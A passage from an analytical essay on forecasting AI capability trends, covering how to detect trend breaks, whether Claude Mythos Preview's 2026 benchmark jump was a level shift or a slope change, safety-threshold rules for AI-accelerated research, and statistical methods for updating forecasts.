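Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures also differ in whether they show a break. Models came to need much less computing to match the experts, but their final results improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The acceleration may therefore be limited to efficiency. Even after the search shows that a series changed, the forecaster has to decide whether it measures the right thing.

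### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, need a rule for a different purpose. They want a common test for when AI has sped up AI research so much that every company should take extra precautions. Their rule compares a company's newest record-setter with an earlier one:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / (time between releases)

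The threshold is a rate at least five times a fixed baseline, measured over at least three months. If the previous record-setter is less than three months old, the rate is measured from the most recent one that is at least three months old.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's framework refers to two years of progress in one. If "several" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress, because five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year adds 4 · 1/4 = 1 year, and double the normal rate for a year adds the same.

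The baseline stays fixed because a moving one would hide gradual acceleration. Each model that beat the recent rate of progress would raise the baseline for the next, so progress could become much faster without ever reaching five times its recent rate. For Anthropic, the baseline is the rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year.

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so Anterola and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the baseline. The ratio would be 3.29 against Opus 4.6. Neither ratio reaches the threshold of five.

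These scores were read off Anthropic's chart, which adds some error. Over the 61 days since Opus 4.6, a one-point error changes the ratio by almost 0.4. The ratio also depends on the method. For the period since Opus 4.5, using the difference between the two scores gives 2.66, while Anthropic's fitted lines give 1.86.

Ordinary scatter will hardly ever cause a false alarm under this rule. To cross the threshold in exactly three months, a model has to gain about 20 points, slightly more than the gap between the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Normal progress would account for four of those points, and a scatter of 1.2 points per model would almost never produce the other 16.

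The rule may instead miss important changes. A permanent doubling of the rate would give a ratio of about 2 at every release and never trigger it. A level shift would have to equal a whole year's progress to trigger it, and the required jump grows with the time between releases. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. Because the rule uses only two scores, a ratio above the threshold doesn't show whether there was a single jump or a lasting change of rate. The rule may work as a minimum trigger for safety measures, but a forecaster should not take a ratio below five as evidence that the old trend continues.

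### How quickly the new slope becomes clear

How many models are enough depends mainly on the scatter and the time they cover. Suppose an off-trend model starts a new line and later ones arrive at equal intervals. With N models on the new line, including the one that started it, the standard error of the slope is

s / (Δ · √(N(N² − 1)/12))

where s is the scatter and Δ the time between releases. The table assumes releases every two months. For the ECI, the scatter is 1.2 points and the old trend is 14.2 points a year. For METR's time horizon, the scatter is half a doubling and the old doubling time is 131 days. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a true doubling of the rate with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

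| Further models | Months of waiting | Standard error, ECI points a year | 90% interval for an estimated slope ratio of 2, ECI | Doubling detected, ECI | Doubling detected, time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.8–3.2 | 40% | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 1.4–2.6 | 87% | 37% |
| 3 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.6–2.4 | over 99% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.8–2.2 | over 99% | 99% |

With one further model, an estimated ratio of 2 is still compatible with no acceleration. Going from one to five further models divides the standard error by six, because each release adds an observation and extends the period the line covers. The length of that period matters a lot, since three further models at monthly intervals would leave a standard error of 6.4 points a year, which is larger than the error with two models at two-month intervals.

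The table is optimistic because it treats the old rate and the breakpoint as known and takes the scatter from older models. If the forecaster estimated the scatter from the new line alone, one further model would give no interval. Two would give a 90% interval of plus or minus 32 points a year, because only one observation would be left over to estimate the scatter.

The off-trend model's score is probably partly luck, and if so, a new trend line starting from it will start too high and rise too slowly. If the score is two points too high, the estimated slope is 12 points a year too low with one later model, 6 with two, 3.6 with three and 1.7 with five. With one later model, the error could hide nearly all of a doubling in the slope.

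A forecaster who follows the ECI should expect to need two or three further record-setting models, or four to six months, to recognise that the rate has doubled. With time horizons, recognising it will probably take about five models and most of a year. A smaller change takes longer to recognise. If the rate rises by half, the chance of detecting it on the ECI is 40% after two further models and 71% after three.

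## Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

Enough models have followed Claude Mythos Preview to compare what a forecaster could infer from its score in April 2026 with what happened next.

### Anthropic's explanation in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version. On the AECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend line through earlier record-setting models, equivalent to about five months of progress. Anthropic called this a change in slope but did not know whether it would last.

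The cause mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one by automating AI research. A steeper trend with any other cause doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. Anthropic concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic kept the details secret and shared more only with external reviewers. But as Todd notes, METR found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, so researchers who report little help probably didn't get much.

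Anthropic also argued that the slope up to April reflects how it built Mythos Preview, and that the model had not yet helped to build a successor. Anyone can check this argument, but it shows only that Mythos Preview did not cause its own lead, and earlier Claude models could still have caused it.

A third argument used a survey. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic said that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. A doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. A simple way to express the relation is

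overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^ε

where ε describes how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain is needed for a doubling, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Todd is less optimistic about the safety margin. He expects a 1.6-fold gain to speed up progress by a factor of 1.2, which implies an ε of about 0.39. With that value, a fourfold gain gives a factor of 1.7, and a sixfold gain would be enough for a doubling.

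However, the models that helped to build Mythos Preview were weaker than it. According to Todd, Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times on average. Even with Todd's higher ε, that gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4. Anthropic's lowest slope ratio was 1.86, so help from earlier models could explain at most about half of the extra growth, and less if staff overestimated their productivity gains. This evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the survey about Mythos Preview does, although it relies on self-reports and an uncertain ε.

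Finally, Anthropic followed up on several internal claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model carried it out. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it looked mainly at positive claims. Outsiders can't check these cases either, and like the survey, they concern the work Mythos Preview did, not the work that went into building it.

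In an outside test, an early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. If a model like this sped up research a lot, the effect should appear in its successors' scores.

### What forecasters made of it

Todd considered four explanations for the apparent acceleration. Each implies something different about later models.

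| Explanation | Lead over the old line in later models |
|---|---|
| Fluke | disappears |
| Unusually large training run | lasts if later budgets stay on the higher path, otherwise shrinks |
| General skill at long, independent tasks | grows, mainly on tasks of that kind |
| AI making researchers much faster | grows on most measures |

He thought the first two were the most plausible but could not rule out any of them. He also mentioned, as a kind of fluke, that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. In that case the lead over Anthropic's own trend line would last but not grow.

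The third explanation assumes that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, so a model that can manage tasks that take several weeks should soon manage tasks that take several months. A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't work this way. A junior developer who can deliver a major feature alone can't necessarily plan and guide a project with a million lines of code.

Todd also named five things to watch over the following three months:

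- Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon
- whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its own fast rate or slow to OpenAI's
- better estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers
- whether the price of computing power would keep rising

Revenue and computing prices are slow and indirect signs, since both also depend on competition and the supply of chips. The time horizon was the quickest to check. Todd expected about 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%, based on the past relation between AECI scores and time horizons. METR's estimate at 50% was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which neither confirms nor refutes Todd's figure. METR's estimate is also about what the trend would predict, extended from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

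The 80% horizon is more informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts its doubling time for frontier models since September 2024 at 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. If about ten models came out at regular intervals over that period and Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, a 6-hour result for Mythos Preview would have cut the doubling time to roughly three and a half months. Mythos Preview was therefore probably above METR's 80% trend, but by much less than Todd had expected when he predicted six months of progress in two months.

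The essay from the same spring that projected a one-month doubling time, cited above, gave an even higher estimate. It converted the AECI jump into almost three doublings, which would take the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87, beyond the top of METR's interval. The essay still judged Mythos Preview a likely outlier, mainly because it seemed to belong to a new, larger class of models, so later models might fall back toward the trend once training budgets returned to their usual path. The threefold speed-up behind the projection implied a gain of about 7 AECI points by early June, whereas Anthropic's next record-setting model gained 2.4.

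### A second developer on the cyber tests

AISI tracks a time horizon for cybersecurity using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each model can read and write at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task.

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which means the horizon grows 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. When AISI left out any single model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

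Mythos Preview then far exceeded both trends, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If it was on the trend line, a model released in early April 2026 should have had a horizon of about 28 minutes at the slower rate and 40 minutes at the faster one. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and solved the other every time once AISI removed the token limit.

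Those six tasks are far too few to establish how long the horizons are. If a model can either always or never solve each long task, one that can solve 61% of such tasks would still get all six right 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well below 80% to nearly 100%. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show where the models would start to fail. AISI also has only a few human completion times for the six long tasks. If its estimates of their lengths are double the true values, both models' horizons could be too long by up to one doubling, or 4.7 months of progress.

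GPT-5.5's result makes it much less likely that Mythos Preview's was a fluke, because whatever was peculiar to Anthropic's model or its training would not have helped OpenAI's. But a fault in the task suite would have helped both. A forecaster might start with a 40% chance of a fluke, 40% of a general advance and 20% of a faulty suite, in which the long tasks are easier than their recorded lengths suggest. If GPT-5.5 had a 10% chance of exceeding the trend given a fluke and a 90% chance otherwise, its result lowers the probability of a fluke to 7% and raises the other two to 62% and 31%. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever the result is equally likely under a general advance and a faulty suite, it leaves the ratio between them unchanged, here two to one.

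AISI also runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. These results don't depend on estimates of task length, so they make it more likely that the advance was real, although there are only two ranges and neither has active defenders.

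The token limit can't explain the jump either. It lowers every model's score, but newer models gain the most from larger token budgets, so the limit makes their lead look smaller than it is.

AISI's latest results come from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the version it first tested. A forecaster who plots those results at 7 April may exaggerate the lead a little by counting some later progress as part of the original jump.

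The two releases were also so close together that they provide almost no evidence about the rate of progress afterwards. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend rises by only a tenth of a doubling in two weeks. On AISI's measure, then, an outlier is unlikely, but the two results fit a level shift and a slope change equally well. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

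### What later Claude models scored

Anthropic's index shows the rate of progress better because Anthropic kept scoring new models on it. But Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change too. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the April chart, 158.3 in May and 158.9 in June. Comparing the June score of its successor, Claude Mythos 5, with Mythos Preview's April score would have suggested almost no progress in two months.

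Comparing each model with Mythos Preview's score from a similar time avoids most of this problem:

gap to old line = 5.8 + (new score − Mythos Preview's score) − (rise of the old line since 7 April)

The old line rises 13.6 points a year. The calculation assumes that Mythos Preview's own gap stayed at 5.8 points when the index changed.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score minus Mythos Preview's | Rise of the old line | Gap to the old line |
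|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 | 0 | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | −4.2 | 0.3 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | −2.8 | 1.9 | +1.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | +2.4 | 2.3 | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | +3.2 | 4.0 | +5.0 |

Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.7 was +1.0, based on the original scores, so the method seems to work reasonably well. The table's scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from May, when Anthropic used only 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it used for previous launches.

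These two models were back near the old line, but that is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, though some readers concluded this. Opus 4.7 came out only 51 days after Anthropic's staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, which left little time for it to help with Opus 4.7's development. Both models also belonged to the smaller Opus class and scored below Mythos Preview. Their results show that the jump did not immediately extend to all of Anthropic's models, but they don't establish the trend among its best models.

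Mythos 5 was a much better test because it set a new record. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, which was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview. The old trend predicted a rise of 2.3 points over the 63 days between them. Anthropic reasoned that if gains were compounding, the new model would have landed further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview had. The gap had hardly changed, so in June Anthropic interpreted the record as a single upward shift in the old trend, rather than the change in slope that Mythos Preview had seemed to show in April.

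The next table compares the observed gaps with the gaps predicted under different readings. The slope ratios are the ends of the range Anthropic published in April.

| Reading | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | +5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Jump, then 1.86 times the old rate | +5.8 | +7.8 | +9.3 |
| Jump, then 4.3 times the old rate | +5.8 | +13.5 | +19.1 |
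| No jump, 1.86 times the old rate since Opus 4.5 | +4.3 | +6.3 | +7.8 |
| Observed | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.0 |

Two later models scored close to the raised line, which rules out the simplest kind of outlier, a lucky score that the next release fails to match. A ratio of 4.3 is as hard to defend as that explanation. The lower ratio of 1.86 needs more scrutiny because scores on this index are uncertain. Mythos 5's 95% interval runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the near-perfect match with the old rate in June was partly luck.

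A line through the scores of Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 rises 11 points a year, slightly less than the old rate of 13.6. If scores scatter around the line by 1.2 points, as those of record-setting models do on the public index, the 90% interval for the slope is about 2 to 20 points a year. That excludes a rate of 25, which is 1.86 times the old one. If each score instead has an error of about two points, as Anthropic's published intervals imply, the 90% interval is −5 to 27, which includes 25. This second interval is probably too wide, because errors shared by all three models would cancel. The evidence against a jump followed by a faster rate is fairly good, but it isn't conclusive because it rests on three scores from three and a half months.

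### When Opus 5 reached the higher line

Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, nominally the highest AECI so far, but couldn't distinguish it statistically from Mythos 5. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not see a further change in slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

It also left Opus 5 out of its slope calculation, on the grounds that the model did not advance the frontier. But the rule it set out in April excludes only models that fail to set a company record, so Opus 5 belongs in the fit. Leaving it out is defensible because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 was tiny, but a rule that depends on statistical significance should apply to every model. The exclusion makes little difference here, because adding Opus 5 would lower the estimated rate.

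Someone who followed only Opus models would have placed the break in July. Scores rose by about six points in the 57 days between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a rate of nearly 40 points a year. The old trend line accounts for only about two of those six points. The apparent acceleration was mostly a second class of models catching up with the first. The exact rate is unreliable because the scores come from different editions, but the jump shows how a level shift can look like several breaks when it reaches a company's models one class at a time.

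Todd's explanation, an unusually large training run, fits the spring well, when the larger model was ahead and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not. By July, models outside the Mythos class were ahead too. Either Anthropic had found improvements that also worked in its Opus models, or it had transferred some of the larger model's abilities to them. In both cases, the jump had become part of the company's normal level, as a lasting shift requires.

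Anthropic also said it would have expected more of its staff to switch to Opus 5 if the model had been a bigger practical advance in AI research than its small lead over Mythos 5 suggested. The company's internal measures of research speed showed no sudden change either, though outsiders can see only part of those measures.

Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, does not help to decide between the readings. Anthropic said it did not advance the company's capability frontier, which is normal for a model in a less capable class. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, was on the trend that the earlier Mythos models had set. On the published AECI scores, the lead over the old line had therefore lasted about five months with no clear sign of growth.

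### The public index

Nothing comparable happened on the public ECI in the spring. Todd's second indicator was whether the next big releases would be above the trend on that index. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 1.5 points above Epoch AI's line in April, close to the normal scatter of 1.2 points, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it in June, within that scatter. The two best models of July were more than two points below the line.

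Fable 5's result also allows a new estimate of Mythos Preview's missing public score. Anthropic says Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public index, and Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index. If a point means the same on both indices, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160.1 on the public one. If Anthropic's scale is somewhat stretched, as Todd had heard, the gap on the public index would be smaller and Mythos Preview's score would be closer to 160.6.

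Epoch's trend line was at 159.5 on 7 April, so the model would have been between half a month and one month ahead of the industry, slightly less than Naam's converted score of about 161 implies. This estimate uses Anthropic's scores only for the small gap between two similar models, whereas Naam's conversion depends on the whole scale. But the estimate also has a weakness, because Fable 5's safeguards redirect some biology and cybersecurity questions to an older model, which may have lowered Fable 5's public score.

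A forecaster who added the full 5.8-point jump to the public trend would have expected a frontier score of almost 168 in June, when Fable 5 scored 162.5. The jump was real for Anthropic's own models, but the result was within the ordinary scatter around the industry trend.

### A jump or an earlier acceleration?

The main evidence against a simple level shift is METR's finding that AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI.

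This could be consistent with the steady gap, because a faster rate that began before Mythos Preview could have produced most of its lead without any jump. A ratio of 1.86 since Opus 4.5 predicts gaps of 4.3 points in April and 6.3 in June, both close to the observed 5.8. Opus 5 fits less well, with a gap of 5.0 points instead of the predicted 7.8, a miss of nearly two standard deviations of the prediction error used earlier. The published scores therefore somewhat favour a jump, but mainly because of Opus 5, which Anthropic itself did not count as a frontier model. METR also saw unreleased models, which outsiders can't plot.

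METR's attribution and Anthropic's denial in April may be partly compatible because they cover different periods. Anthropic was explaining the work that led to Mythos Preview, while METR's period continues for months after it. If AI contributed little at first and much more later, both could be largely right. This would also fit the calculation from the February survey, in which earlier models could explain some of the extra growth but not most of it.

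The straight line through the public scores of Anthropic's earlier best models reaches about 163.9 on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2, from that month, scored 174, about 10 points above the line, whereas Fable 5 was 4.5 points above it in June. Epoch revised its index in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose by three points. If Fable 5.2's score is also three points higher than it would have been on the old scale, its lead is about 7 points.

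The lead should have stayed at 4.5 under a pure level shift and risen to 9.5 under a slope ratio of 1.86 since June. A second jump would also fit, and the score might be an outlier, since no later Claude model has confirmed it yet. Through September, a level shift best described Anthropic's own index. After Fable 5.2 and METR's estimate, a lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress is at least as likely as a level shift, and if it happened, it may have begun before Mythos Preview.

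## Should a forecaster update at once or wait for the next release?

When Mythos Preview's score came out in April 2026, forecasters could revise their forecasts at once or wait until more models had been released. They face the same choice with Fable 5.2.

The argument for revising at once comes from probability theory. A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise an estimate in a known direction, because whatever makes the revision likely is already a reason to make it. Take the earlier example of a threshold 20 points above the old line, which the old trend reaches in 17.6 months. After the score, the forecaster gave the outlier 44% and the two lasting changes 28% each. Suppose the next few models will show whether the gap lasts. If it does, the average wait is 9.6 months, halfway between 12.5 for the level shift and 6.7 for the slope change. If it doesn't, the wait is still 17.6 months.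 Measured from the same date, the estimate the forecaster should expect to hold later is

0.56 · 9.6 + 0.44 · 17.6 ≈ 13.1 months

A forecaster who holds these beliefs and still publishes 17.6 months expects to cut the forecast later by four and a half months. That figure is right only if the forecaster is certain the score is an outlier.

The argument for waiting is that the inputs to this calculation are least reliable on launch day. The developer has chosen which results to announce, and outsiders have run few tests. Published scores also change, as METR's and Epoch AI's revisions showed. A forecast that jumps at every launch is also hard to use, because anyone who hires staff or writes rules based on it has to change plans after each reversal.

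People who revise at once may also revise too far. A forecaster who takes the steeper slope at face value moves to 6.7 months, 6.4 months below the 13.1 that the evidence supports. One who ignores the score is off by only 4.5 months. Waiting can therefore be a good rule for someone who tends to overreact, even though an ideal reasoner should update at once.

### Do people overreact?

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler tested this with 500 people recruited online. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Each participant saw one card from that deck and stated the chance that the deck was green. If 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck are diamonds, seeing a diamond should raise that chance from 50%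 to 60%.

The experiment used 16 strengths of evidence, from decks that were almost identical to decks with about 95% and 5% diamonds. If p is the correct answer after a card that favours green, the strength of the evidence is S = ln(p / (1 − p)). On average, participants answered as if the strength were

0.88 · S^0.76

The table shows the answers this curve gives.

| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted curve |
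|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting at 64%, where the card is 1.8 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other. Earlier laboratory studies mostly found underreaction, but they rarely tested weaker evidence.

Much of what people discuss on launch day, such as an impressive demonstration or one benchmark a little above its trend, is weak evidence by this standard. The experiment suggests that forecasters will give it too much weight. A score 5.8 points above the line is stronger evidence, since under the earlier assumptions it was about 24 times as probable with a break as without one. Someone who misjudged it as the participants misjudged the cards would treat it as only eight times as probable and put the chance of a break at 31% instead of 56%.

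That comparison applies the experiment outside its original conditions, because the participants started from even odds, while the forecaster starts with a 1 in 20 chance of a break. A forecaster who forgot how rare breaks are would put that chance at 89% after misjudging the evidence in the same way. So the same person could underrate the score as evidence and still overstate the chance of a break.

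Participants gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card with the same total evidence. Forecasters who wait for several models may likewise update too little when the models arrive. Participants could also pay to see cards. Most bought at least one when the evidence was too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few when it was strong. A forecaster would make the equivalent mistake by following every leaked benchmark but never paying for a retest on fresh tasks.

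Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in markets, where nobody knows the correct probability. They used a property of consistent forecasts. If π is the probability of an event, then on average

sum of (change in π)² = fall in π · (1 − π)

The left side measures how much the forecast moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty disappears. In over five million sports bets and four million daily prices of stock-index options, prices moved too much when the outcome was a long way away and generally too little shortly before it.

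AI forecasters can use the equation to check whether they are revising too much. A forecast that starts at 50% has 0.25 of uncertainty to lose before the answer is known, and a 20-point swing uses 0.04 of that. If the forecast swings by 20 points at each new ECI record, about every seven weeks, six swings use nearly the whole amount within ten months. For a question about 2030, that is far too much movement unless the forecaster has also become nearly certain. A five-point revision uses 0.0025, so it would take a hundred of them to use the full 0.25. The equation holds only on average, so a forecaster should apply it to a set of questions rather than use it to judge a single forecast.

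### Small steps by accurate forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide some support for revising often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and forecasters could revise their forecasts whenever they liked.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2 · (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The study split forecasters at the median by how often they revised and by how much, then compared their scores on other questions.

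| Revisions | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

A forecaster who always gave 62% to the outcome that happened would earn the best of these scores, and one who always gave 54% would earn the worst. On average, forecasters made two forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 20 percentage points at a time. The top 2% from each season of the tournament later made five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

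Making smaller revisions doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every revision up to 30% smaller, the Brier scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making revisions 20 to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. Forecasters who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Those who revised often started no better than others but were more accurate by the end.

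Evidence from training also favors smaller revisions. The tournament randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour of training that covered base rates, among other things. Trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller, and the group estimated that the smaller revisions accounted for 29% of their gain in accuracy.

A good first forecast of a capability trend includes a realistic probability that the trend will break, even before any result points to one. The forecaster can then respond to a surprising score by raising that probability from, say, 5%, whereas a forecaster who has only a straight line must ignore the score or start again.

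These results may not carry over fully to AI. The tournament included sudden developments such as the Arab Spring, but many of the cues available to forecasters were subtle. The study cautions that its results may not hold where large shifts are far more common, such as in clinical trials, where data come in a few highly informative releases. AI models also arrive a few at a time, so an occasional large revision should not count against a forecaster.

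### Correcting the level of a forecast

Economists have long had to forecast after crises and policy changes that might have broken their models. A common remedy is the intercept correction. The forecaster keeps the model but adds its latest error to the forecasts that follow:

corrected forecast = old line + latest residual

For Mythos Preview, this raises the old line by 5.8 points and leaves the slope alone. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out the costs and benefits. The correction removes the average error that a lasting jump would cause. But the latest residual also contains that observation's own noise, which then enters every corrected forecast. If the jump is δ and scores scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the expected squared errors for the next model are

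old line: σ² + δ²

corrected line: 2σ²

The correction forecasts better than the old trend line if the lasting jump is larger than σ, which is about 1.2 points for record-setters on the ECI. If nothing has changed, the correction doubles the squared error. In the economic models that Clements and Hendry analysed, where each period's error affects the next, the squared error increases even more for forecasts further ahead.

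They tried the method on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted the model to data up to 1979 and forecast the years to early 1993, a period in which a recession and new government policies may have changed the old relationships. The table combines their reported average error and spread of errors for the price level.

| Forecast horizon | Old model | Corrected by the last error | Corrected by the average of four errors |
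|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 quarters | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 8 quarters | 5.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| 12 quarters | 7.4% | 15.2% | 10.6% |

Correcting forecasts by a single error made them more accurate one quarter ahead but less accurate a year or more ahead. Correcting by the average of four errors helped up to a year ahead. For wages, where the old model's average error was larger, the four-error correction beat the old model at all four horizons. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can therefore use a correction based on one model for the next release or two, but should be wary of extending it to 2030.

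These results are for a forecaster who applies the whole correction. Someone who isn't sure that a gap will last can apply part of it. Suppose a gap e lasts with probability q and otherwise disappears. Adding a fraction a of it to the line gives, on top of ordinary scatter, an expected squared error of

e² · (q · (1 − a)² + (1 − q) · a²)

This is smallest when a = q, so the best correction is the gap times the probability that it will last. With a gap of 5.8 points and a probability of 56%, the correction is 3.2 points, or nearly three months of progress.

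| Correction | Typical extra error for the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 points |
| Full, 5.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Partial, 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

The uncertainty also has to grow. Before the score, the forecast for the next model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With the partial correction it is 3.2, because the gap may last in full or vanish. This approach meets much of the case for updating at once and much of the case for waiting, since the forecast uses the new evidence on the first day without making a full revision that it may later have to reverse.

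Anthropic's later models provide a small check on these corrections. For Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the typical error would have been 3.9 points with no correction, 3.3 with the full correction and 2.1 with the partial one. A forecaster who cared only about Anthropic's best models would have done better with the full correction, but nobody could have known that in April.

Interpreting an ambiguous final observation is a general problem in forecasting. Castle and Clements's *Robust approaches to forecasting* compares methods for cases where the latest figure may contain a measurement error, a one-off disturbance or a lasting shift, and derives each method's bias and error variance.

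### Long and short windows

A forecaster who suspects a new slope also has to decide how much of the old data to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before the break often improves the forecast. Old data bias the forecast towards the old trend, but they also make it less noisy. Keeping more of them helps when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, or when the newer observations are noisier than the older ones. The last two conditions usually hold for a newly suspected break in AI progress.

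The table applies this to the ECI, using the standard errors given earlier for a new slope when models come out every two months. It compares the old slope of 14.2 points a year, the new estimate and the average of the two. The old slope is treated as exactly known.

| True change in the rate | Later models | Error of the old slope | Error of the new slope | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
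| None | 1 | 0 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Up by half | 1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Doubled | 1 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Up by half | 3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Doubled | 3 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

After one later model, averaging the old and new slopes beats using either alone if the rate has changed, even if it has doubled. After three, the new slope is the better choice for any large change. If the rate hasn't changed, the old slope is always best, and averaging gives up some accuracy to protect against a change. The new slope beats the old one only if the true change exceeds the new slope's standard error, while an equal-weight average beats the old slope if the change exceeds 0.58 times that error.

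Pesaran and Timmermann compared such methods in simulations with 100 to 200 observations. Without a break, fitting all the data gave the best forecasts, and averaging over windows of many lengths raised squared error by only two or three percent. With a small break, averaging without trying to date the break did particularly well. With a large break, estimating the date and then relying mainly on later data worked better. When only the amount of noise changed, using all the data was generally best.

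They also suggest that a window should contain at least two or three observations for each number the forecaster estimates, which means four to six models for a straight line. By that standard, nobody should base a forecast on a new line alone until three to five more models have come out after the off-trend one. Capability trends have far fewer observations than these simulations, so a break is even harder to date and the case for averaging is stronger.

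### What AI forecasters have done

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated at once in one case and waited in another, within a few months. In early 2025, after the releases of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, he moved his median date for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, from 2027 to 2028. When asked that spring whether METR's results and newer models, including o3, had changed his view, he decided to wait for the summer. He said that if the time horizon trend was already speeding up, that would be clear by then and his dates would move earlier.

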